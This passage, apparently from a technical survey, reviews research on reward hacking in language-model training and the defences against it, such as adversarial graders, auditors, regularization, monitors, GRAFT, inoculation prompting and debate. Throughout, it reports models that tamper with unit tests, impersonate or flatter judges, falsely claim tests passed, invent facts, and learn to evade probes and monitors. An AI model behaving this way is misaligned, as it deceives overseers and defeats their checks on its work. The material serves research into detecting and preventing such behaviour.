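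The verifier has to keep improving for this reason. Shao and colleagues retrained it on new proofs from the policy, which they labelled by having the verifier analyse each proof many times. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it if enough of the analyses with that score held up under meta-verification. It received a 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks.

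Mathematicians marked the final model's best proofs, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. When a proof was incomplete, the model usually identified the real gap. These marks are good evidence that the policy had not simply learned to get high scores from its verifier, but they reflect the whole system and do not isolate the effect of the self-assessment reward. The approach also depends on a reader being able to point to faults in the text, which is possible for proofs but not for many essays.

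### Training the grader against an adversary

Instead of waiting for the policy to find flaws, a developer can train another model to look for them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker whose answers score well with the target reward model and badly with a second one. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

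whenever the target's score $R_1$ is above what an ordinary answer would get. $R_2$ is the second model's score, and $\lambda$ is a weight, usually greater than 1, that pushes the attacker towards answers the second model considers very poor. If the target's score is too low, the attacker gets a smaller reward instead.

The attacker found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attacks succeeded 79% to 100% of the time. Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary answer was marked as better than an attack to the reward model's training data, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded.

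Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. Their best quality in a simulated test was only slightly higher, so the repair mainly delayed the decline in quality. It did not noticeably harm the reward model's general accuracy, which rose from 83.3% to 84.0% on a standard benchmark. Using more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the trained policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The procedure used about three times as much computing power as standard training.

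The method cannot detect an answer that both reward models score too highly. Flattering answers could well go undetected if both models were trained on the judgments of people who liked flattery.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and add a detector. One model, the Hacker, learns to earn high rewards without being caught. Another, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. The two train against each other. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use it to scale the reward in an ordinary training run:

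$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with the Auditor's average rating for genuine answers (0.89) keeps 79% of its reward, while one with the average rating for exploits (0.21) keeps about 4%.

The researchers tested this on three kinds of reward hacking. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. The length test measures padding, and the coding test measures cheating on unit tests, which is tampering. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

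| Training | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Cheating on code | Helpfulness in the sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Reward model retrained with Bukharin's method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 |
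| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 |

The last two rows use the same Hacker, so the difference comes from how the researchers used its answers. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-time fix, whereas the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen during that training, so a policy might learn to get around it. The Auditor more likely does better because it uses the reward model's activations rather than only a score, and those activations separated genuine answers from exploits that had earned almost the same reward.

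The Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of answers, and genuine answers lost about a fifth of their reward on average. It also changed the ranking of some genuine answers, so the policy sometimes earned less for the better of two good answers. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padding fairly well, and one trained on padding detected sycophancy fairly well, but neither was much better than chance at detecting cheating on code. The method needs access to the reward model's activations, and it can miss exploits that arise because the people who labelled the training data preferred the wrong answers.

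An older approach trains the grader and its adversary together. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small verifier to judge solutions to grade-school math problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They then trained the verifier on solutions from both provers and repeated the process. The verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became easier to check, but that prover was less accurate than one trained only to be correct.

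The game needs tasks with known answers, because the sneaky prover should be rewarded only when its solution is wrong. If a language model judged the solutions instead, a wrong solution that fooled both it and the verifier would be labelled correct, and the next round would train the verifier to accept it. The verifier would become robust only to mistakes that the labelling model could detect. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that later work would need few or no known answers.

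*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a follow-up, addresses the loss of accuracy by using two models. The solver learns only to be correct, and the translator rewrites its solutions in a form the verifier can check. The paper reports stable training without the loss of accuracy. But the solver still has to learn what is correct from some other source, so this design does not by itself extend the game to open-ended work.

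### Whether patching converges

Repairs to a grader converge if each round leaves fewer exploits and makes them harder to find. If the policy soon finds a new exploit, the repair has only replaced one with another, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked a single pattern. Blocking one pattern is the weakest possible repair, however. The repaired Qwen3-30B judge did better because it also rejected blank answers that its training had not covered.

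Whether patching the grader converges probably depends heavily on the kind of manipulation. Empty answers all lack a result, and a few thousand varied examples can teach a grader to check for one, so patching has a reasonable chance of converging. A false claim inside a long, partly correct answer has no such marker. The grader has to compare the claim with the work every time, and more examples of false claims won't help if it cannot judge the work. No published repair has shown convergence for this kind of text.

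A failed attack is weak evidence of convergence. When Li and colleagues repeated their search on the repaired judges, none of the 50 candidate strings worked on Omni-Judge and none of the 807 worked on Qwen3-30B. But the same kind of search had found almost nothing on Omni-Judge before the repair. Bukharin's two rounds are similarly limited as evidence because they ended when one particular attacker stopped succeeding.

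A low false-positive rate can be misleading. Li's pooled strings produced false positives from General-Verifier on less than 4% of problems in every question set, yet all five policies trained against it collapsed. They had learned to write unfinished solutions, and the verifier filled in the missing answers and accepted the solutions. Huang and colleagues had seen no exploitation of the same verifier in their runs with other policies, so a verifier that works in training with one policy may still fail with another.

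Repeated rounds of repair and training would give better evidence. After each repair, the developer would train several new policies of different sizes and model families against the grader, for longer than manipulation previously took to appear. The developer would then measure the damage with a reference check that played no part in the repair. If the repairs were making the grader harder to manipulate, manipulation would start later in each round or not at all, and the grader would still accept as many correct answers as before. If each repair only led policies to a different exploit, manipulation would start at about the same point in training but use different text.

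Such a test needs many runs. None of the ten MATH runs with Li's repaired judge collapsed, but the true collapse rate could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues did not test repeated repairs, and their main comparison used a very small policy. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the unrepaired judge, it exploited the judge less but did not stop, with between 96 and 191 wrongly accepted answers in each of three runs.

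## Changing the training when the grader can still be manipulated

Even a repaired grader may accept false claims in long answers, so developers often have to train with a grader that the policy could manipulate. The simplest safeguard is to stop the run when the warning signs described earlier appear, but this also ends any real improvement in the policy's answers. Several other methods let the run continue while limiting what the policy learns from undeserved rewards.

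### Staying close to the starting model

The oldest of these methods is the *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Training then maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \cdot \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. A reward model usually learns from answers like those of the starting model, so it should be most accurate on similar answers.

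This penalty can be small for a short exploit. Suppose the starting model gives a certain phrase as its whole answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the trained policy gives it every time. The KL divergence is then ln(10,000), or about 9.2. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the penalty is about 0.09, while the exploit can earn a reward of 1. An honest improvement that makes each token of a 500-token answer 2% more probable has a divergence of about 9.9, so its penalty is slightly larger. Raising $\beta$ enough to deter the phrase also deters the improvement.

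Gao and colleagues found no measurable gain in the gold score from a KL penalty, and none of the strengths that Liu and colleagues tried prevented the collapse under their non-reasoning judge. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence instead. This penalty grows with the ratio of the two probabilities rather than its logarithm, so it penalises the model far more for making a rare phrase common. But the ratio can also be very large for a long answer that has really improved.

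### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the policy move as far as it likes but steer it away from solutions where the reward is sharply peaked. If an exploit works only with particular formatting, a small change in the model's parameters can lose most of the reward. *Gradient regularization* therefore maximises

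$$J - \gamma \, \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $\nabla J$ is its gradient and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The gradient norm, $\lVert \nabla J \rVert$, shows how steeply the reward changes with the parameters. To estimate the effect of the extra term, the software moves the parameters slightly along the gradient, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one set of runs, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost beside the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

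The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had access to the correct answer and scored the policy's work from 1 to 5. Without regularization, a half-billion-parameter policy learned to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's score rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With either a KL penalty or gradient regularization, the judge's scores stayed more plausible and the policy did not hack the judge excessively. The table gives final accuracy on the test problems; the last two columns are for training with a rule-based checker as the reward.

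| Training | 0.5B policy, LLM judge | 1.5B policy, LLM judge | 0.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularization, the larger policy finished far worse than it started. Gradient regularization gave the best accuracy in every column, but training against the judge with it still gave worse results than training against the rule without any regularization. Where a reliable rule exists, using it helps more than regularizing the training against a weak judge.

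The evidence from open-ended tasks is weaker. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter policy's answers beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. But GPT-4.1-Nano both labelled the reward model's training data and judged the final answers, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4.1-Nano in particular rates highly.

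In the arithmetic run without regularization, the gradient norm rose as the hacking began, but Ackermann and colleagues warn against relying on it to detect hacking. A wrong answer can also earn a high reward over a broad, flat region, and gradient regularization could then push the policy towards hacking while the gradient norm stays low. They did not see this happen, but some manipulation may well be of this kind. For example, GPT-4o accepted many differently worded promises to solve a problem, so a policy could change the wording without losing the reward. The norm can also fall once an exploit works every time, because GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group gets the same score.

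### Penalising or dropping flagged answers

A developer who knows roughly what the hacking looks like can add a *monitor*, a model or program that flags suspicious answers. The developer can then subtract a penalty from the reward of each flagged answer or use *screening*, which drops the answer from the update. A penalty trains the policy to avoid whatever the monitor flags, whereas screening only prevents the policy from learning from those answers.

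*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from December 2025, compared the two on programming problems. The prompt mentioned the function that would test the solution, and the policy, Qwen3-4B, could replace that function by writing its own with the same name. Without intervention, the policy learned to do this within about 100 steps and ended up cheating on 79% of problems. Each intervention had three runs of 200 steps.

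When the monitor identified every case of cheating, penalties left about 0% cheating and screening left 0.9%. Both resulting policies solved more problems than a policy trained with no loophole. Screening left some cheating because the policy could solve a problem correctly and also replace the test. The monitor did not count this as cheating, so training continued to reinforce replacing tests.

Less accurate monitors gave mixed results:

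- When the researchers flipped 10% of the perfect monitor's labels, one of the three penalty runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%.
- A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, was only about 80% accurate during the penalty runs, but none of them learned to cheat. One of the three screening runs did.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, as an LLM judge, was about 50% accurate during training. It caught 85% to 95% of the cheating but also flagged many honest answers. Penalties still gave some protection, while two of the three screening runs learned to cheat. Both methods noticeably reduced how much the policy learned about programming.

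At the same monitor accuracy, screening reduced performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did. But it failed more often because it shrinks the batch. If the monitor drops half the answers, each undetected exploit has roughly twice as much influence on the update.

Whether a penalty works depends partly on how accurate the monitor is. In the coding tests by Wong and colleagues, published in November 2026, a policy earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran, and lost 3 points if its answer was flagged. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25, where the 0.3 is lost to false alarms. With a monitor that is right 70% of the time, cheating earns 1.4 and an honest attempt earns 0.65. On these figures, the monitor has to be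 right more than about 83% of the time for honest attempts to earn more than cheating.

This calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random. Wong and colleagues trained the same kind of model against a probe trained on other tasks and a judge, Qwen3-235B, whose prompt did not describe the loophole. They did ten runs of 400 steps per setting, and most runs still learned to cheat. Simulated monitors with random errors worked at least as well as these real ones, even when the simulated ones were less accurate before training, because random errors give the policy no pattern to exploit.

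The probe tested in December probably did better because it was trained on examples of the same cheating it was meant to catch. A developer facing an unknown exploit does not have such examples. Wong and colleagues also found that a probe trained on the exact exploit stopped the cheating, although the policy still learned to evade the probe in new runs.

Training on easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. All unmonitored runs on the hard problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% of those on the easy problems, where cheating also began about 70 steps later. This agrees with what Lyu and colleagues found for manipulative strings.

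### What these tests say about persuasive text

The December benchmark and most of the November experiments concern a coding loophole, so applying their results to persuasive text is an inference. The difference could matter a great deal, because a monitor can find a replaced test by reading the code, but to catch a false claim in an essay, it has to make the same judgement that the grader got wrong.

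Even so, some policies in the coding experiments ended up persuading the monitor. In unmonitored runs, 5% of cheating answers had an explanation after the code, compared with 29% in runs with the judge. The share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. A few also printed a message that all tests had passed, which is a false verification claim when the code has bypassed the tests. Each feature was only weakly related to the judge's errors, so none alone explains how the policies escaped detection.

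More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Policies monitored by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems after training, compared with 12.7% under Qwen3-235B. Letting the judge reason first helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse, possibly because GLM 5.1 then gave more weight to misleading comments in the code. The evasion also worked on judges not used in training. In three runs where Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three such judges fell by 30% to 34%.

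Wong and colleagues also ran two tests that are closer to persuasion. In one, a medical chat, the policy earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong diagnosis, to imitate a grader that gives credit for agreeable answers. A basic probe did not reduce this sycophancy. After the researchers made the monitor flag more answers, switched from penalties to screening and used easier questions, sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the flawed reward, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. A judge with similar changes did slightly better, without losing accuracy.

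The other test rewarded biographies for detail as well as accuracy, and the policy learned to invent facts. A stronger judge with a lower threshold for flagging reduced this by 86.2 points, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. Monitors can therefore help outside programming, but in both tests the researchers knew what kind of fault to look for. Neither test included text addressed to the grader or claims that the work had been checked.

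### Why penalties can teach concealment

A penalty can change which exploit earns the most reward. If two exploits earn the same reward and the monitor detects only one, penalising that one leaves the other with the highest reward in the group. GRPO then reinforces the undetected exploit, even if the policy has no information about the monitor.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) raised this concern about monitors that read a model's reasoning. According to Wong and colleagues' summary, penalising such reasoning can fail to stop the hacking while teaching the model to hide its intentions. Drori and colleagues reported in 2026 that the reasoning can become misleading even when the monitor reads only the final output. Other researchers found that training against probes sometimes produced honesty and sometimes evasion.

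In Wong's probe runs, evasion came in two stages. The policy first cheated in ways the probe had never detected. Its activations changed only after cheating had become common, and the probe then missed answers it would once have caught. Screening prevented the second stage but not the first. For judges, screening had no advantage over penalties. Overly strong penalties also made some runs degenerate into writing only incorrect answers, which happened in 40% of runs in the most heavily penalised setting.

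*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect using monitors with deliberate blind spots. In the Countdown-Code puzzle described earlier, the monitor caught every answer that replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other kind of cheating. Under a penalty, Qwen3-8B stopped replacing the test, but in about 26% of its answers it instead removed the rule that each number can be used only once. A developer who trusted this monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. The size of the penalty made little difference.

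A smaller experiment shows the same thing with words. A policy answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and received a small bonus for using any of four emphatic words. The monitor detected "actually", "exactly" and "quite", but not "indeed". When training penalised the words the monitor detected, the policy learned to put "indeed" in its answers. A monitor that detects only some forms of self-praise could similarly lead a policy that writes essays to use the forms it misses.

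### Confining the exploit to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, uses the monitor without changing the reward. It adds two sets of new neurons to the model, the first to keep and the second to delete. Answers that the monitor flags update only the second set, and all other answers update both. After training, the developer deletes the second set, which removes much of the cheating learned in training. Some extra training with only the first set switched on keeps the model working after the deletion.

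In the Countdown-Code experiment, the complete model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers during training. After the researchers deleted the added neurons, the model hardly ever cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. The kinds of cheating that the monitor could not detect never became common, probably because the detectable kind already earned the full reward. When the researchers added and deleted neurons without separating the updates, the final model still cheated on about 22% of problems.

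*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, Anthropic's alignment blog, October 2026) reports experiments with small models and simple monitors. No reinforcement learning test used an LLM judge as the monitor. The researchers chose tasks where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often GRAFT would be the better choice. The deleted neurons can also contain useful skills, and if every answer in training is an exploit, there is no honest work to reinforce.

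### Telling the policy that exploits are allowed

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that works only on the tests, and remove the instruction after training. The model can then learn to exploit the grader when told to, without becoming more likely to do so by default. For grader manipulation, developers would tell the model in the training prompt that influencing the grader is acceptable in this exercise.

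The best evidence from a large developer is Anthropic's report, cited in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), that inoculation reduced broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90% in its production reinforcement learning. The production experiments did not measure how much the trained model still hacked its tasks. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

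Smaller studies did measure this, but their results were inconsistent. Khalifa and colleagues found that two Qwen models cheated on nearly every puzzle during training but almost never after the extra instruction was removed. In *Steering RL Training*, some inoculated policies rarely cheated afterwards, while others cheated almost every time. The prompt that gave the most protection also reduced programming performance the most.

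The main objection to inoculation is that the policy continues to exploit the grader during training, and it learns little about the intended task from the rewards it gets that way. An instruction that permits manipulation may even make the policy more prone to it, and so make it start earlier. A variant called recontextualization is meant to avoid this by generating answers under a prompt that discourages manipulation, then training on those answers under a prompt that permits it.

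The behaviour can also return after training. *Conditional misalignment* found that models can still misbehave when a prompt contains cues resembling the training prompt, even if ordinary tests find no misbehaviour. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned models on reckless advice, using inoculation prompts and some clean examples. When a user repeated the training instruction, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned in the informative tests. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives the behaviour more strongly when its activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the rates may differ after reinforcement learning.

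Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with a new token that users cannot type. On sports advice, this reduced a Qwen model's misalignment under the typed instruction from 32% to 0.1%. The token did much less to reduce sycophancy, measured by how often a model agreed with a user's wrong arithmetic. Qwen agreed 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 17.7% with ordinary inoculation and clean examples, and 27.4% with the new token. Neither method meaningfully reduced the rate in another model, OLMo. Ordinary inoculation had a much larger effect on how often Qwen hard-coded test answers, cutting the rate from 96.3% to 4.9%. Success on coding exploits is therefore weak evidence that inoculation would stop a model from flattering its grader.

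### Choosing a method

The choice depends on which failure the developer expects and whether a monitor can recognise it.

| Method | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Gradual drift towards text that the grader judges badly | A short exploit can earn more than the penalty costs |
| Gradient regularization | Exploits that depend on precise wording or formatting | It may favour an exploit that works in many wordings |
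| Easier prompts | Exploits that take the place of a correct answer | Flattery can accompany a correct answer |
| Monitor with penalties | A known exploit that the monitor recognises in most forms | It favours the forms that the monitor misses |
| Monitor with screening | A known exploit, when a penalty would teach the policy to evade a probe | Undetected exploits gain influence as the batch shrinks |
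| GRAFT | An exploit that the monitor recognises only in some forms | It is untested with LLM monitors in reinforcement learning |
| Inoculation prompting | An exploit that would spread to other tasks or to ordinary use | The exploit continues in training, and similar prompts can revive it |

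## What this means for supervising models stronger than their graders

Every safeguard described so far relies at some point on an answer key, a stronger judge or a person who can tell good work from bad. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise models on work the supervisor cannot fully check. Developers already face a mild form of this problem. A company's newest model is often its strongest, so the model that grades it is weaker, and people can read only a tiny share of the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect that developers could naturally come to train each generation of models with the previous one as judge.

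Most proposals for supervising models stronger than their graders assume a weak judge that reads the stronger model's text. Researchers test these proposals on tasks with known answers and hide the answers from the judge. They can then count the judge's mistakes, which a developer with a real unsolved problem could not do.

### The argument from manipulation

The case against relying on a weak judge has three steps:

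1. Training makes whatever text the judge accepts more probable.
2. When the judge can't check the work, it may accept both correct and misleading answers. Training then favours whichever kind wins acceptance more reliably, and truth helps only if it makes an answer more convincing.
3. The supervisor sees the answers and their scores but cannot tell which kind won.

If all three steps hold, a rising score says little about quality on exactly the tasks where nobody has another way to measure it.

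Reinforcement learning favours what the judge accepts, but only among the answers that the policy writes. Lyu and colleagues had to plant manipulative strings because their small policy almost never produced them. More capable policies may produce such strings on their own. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The policy learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. This commentary appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

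In the same run, accuracy on held-out problems rose to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept climbing. At first, the policy could get more reward by solving more problems, but later manipulating the grader worked better. Training can therefore favor correct answers early on, but may stop favoring them once the easy improvements in accuracy run out.

Kenton and colleagues also say that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tested whether the gap between the two models matters or only the quality of the judge. In one comparison, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters was paired with a judge about six times its size, and a policy with 1.5 billion parameters with a judge about five times its size. If the gap decided the outcome, the first judge should have taken at least as long to fool, but its policy fooled it 3.5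 times sooner. The first judge eventually accepted 86% of wrong answers. The second, which was larger and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, accepted 54%.

This suggests that a better judge helps even if the policy improves too. But nearly all the judges were at least as capable as the policies. The one smaller judge accepted almost every wrong answer, but so did a larger one, so the comparison could reveal little. The experiment therefore hardly tests the situation scalable oversight is meant for, in which the policy is more capable than its judge.

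Supervisors can detect some kinds of manipulation more easily than others. Anyone who read a few of the Gemini policy's answers would notice text that impersonates the judge. Ordinary wrong answers are harder to spot. In one example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. A person can catch that mistake, but even an expert could miss a similar one in a long technical argument.

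### Whether people are harder to mislead

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people directly. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates human judgements. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They trained the question-answering model with one of two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from users of a public chatbot site. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

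The researchers then recruited 35 evaluators for the questions and 10 students for the programs. The evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after training. The false-positive rates below cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

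| Task and reward | Change in human approval | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness does not explain their mistakes.

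Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not see the passages. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not identify correct answers, so they could reward only persuasion. The software also cut short about a third of the programming prompts.

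Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the new policy but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, the policy learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. So the choice of policy also mattered. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they tested only one of the three settings.

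In a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers say that truncation is common in practice and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended, but they now describe their model as a "model organism", a model set up to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it.

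The critique weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It doesn't undermine the finding that people approved many more wrong answers after this training, even though the policy had never received a reward from those people. The flawed setup also resembles the situation researchers worry about, because the grader could not check the facts. But a future model may know the right answer when its grader does not, which this policy usually could not. The study is therefore evidence of what happens when a model can earn reward only through persuasion, and much weaker evidence of what a model would do if it knew the right answer.

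### Setting a second model against the first

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 to help a weak judge. Two equally capable models argue before the judge, and each gains reward only when the other loses it. The judge may be unable to check a long proof but can check the one line that an opponent points out as wrong. The hope is that honesty is the best way to win, because a debater with a false answer has to defend every step while its opponent needs to find only one error.

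Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which is believed to include problems far too hard for the judge alone. But real debaters do not play perfectly. Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can break its argument into many parts and hide the error in one that is easy to state but extremely hard to refute. Both debaters may then be unable to find the flaw, which leaves the judge with nothing definite to check.

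Early debate experiments with language models gave mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a passage the judge couldn't see. Debate helped the judge, and helped more when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. But part of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. When the judge could see everything, as in most of the tests in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the gains were smaller and less consistent.

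In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and a critic agree or disagree with the solution. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with letting the first model argue unopposed. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. A critic therefore seems to help only if it knows more than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims, though five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule.

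Debate may help people more than it helps weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific topics, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

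The people gained more from debate, but they remained far less accurate than these models. Debate brought them only a little above the 50% they would score by guessing between two answers. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, did better and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The debaters were not trained to persuade these judges, and one trained to do so might be harder to resist.

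### Debaters trained by reinforcement learning

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, but researchers have only recently tried this with capable models. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an early success. Training debaters against copies of themselves raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a model to persuade the judge unopposed brought no such gain.

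Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that an opponent limits reward hacking. In their experiment, the policy plays both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25, before any penalties for format or length.

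| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | accuracy fell as the reward rose |
| Debate | 74.7% | accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key instead of a judge | 77.3% | not limited by a judge's errors |

Peak accuracy improves modestly, closing 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

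Getting this result took considerable care. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. When Bob could write at any length, his long critiques won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

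Bob also stopped being honest about correct solutions. One version of his prompt told him to confirm them, but his reward depended on Alice losing, and late in training he rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate, although her replies also became more aggressive.

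In the research update *RL on Debate Games*, Wells and colleagues (2026) saw critics exploit the judge more severely. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in emotional language. In longer debates, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when nobody could reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising, perhaps because training compares answers with one another. Training with a harsh judge can still improve the solver if the judge rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. These results come from one random seed, so another run could differ.

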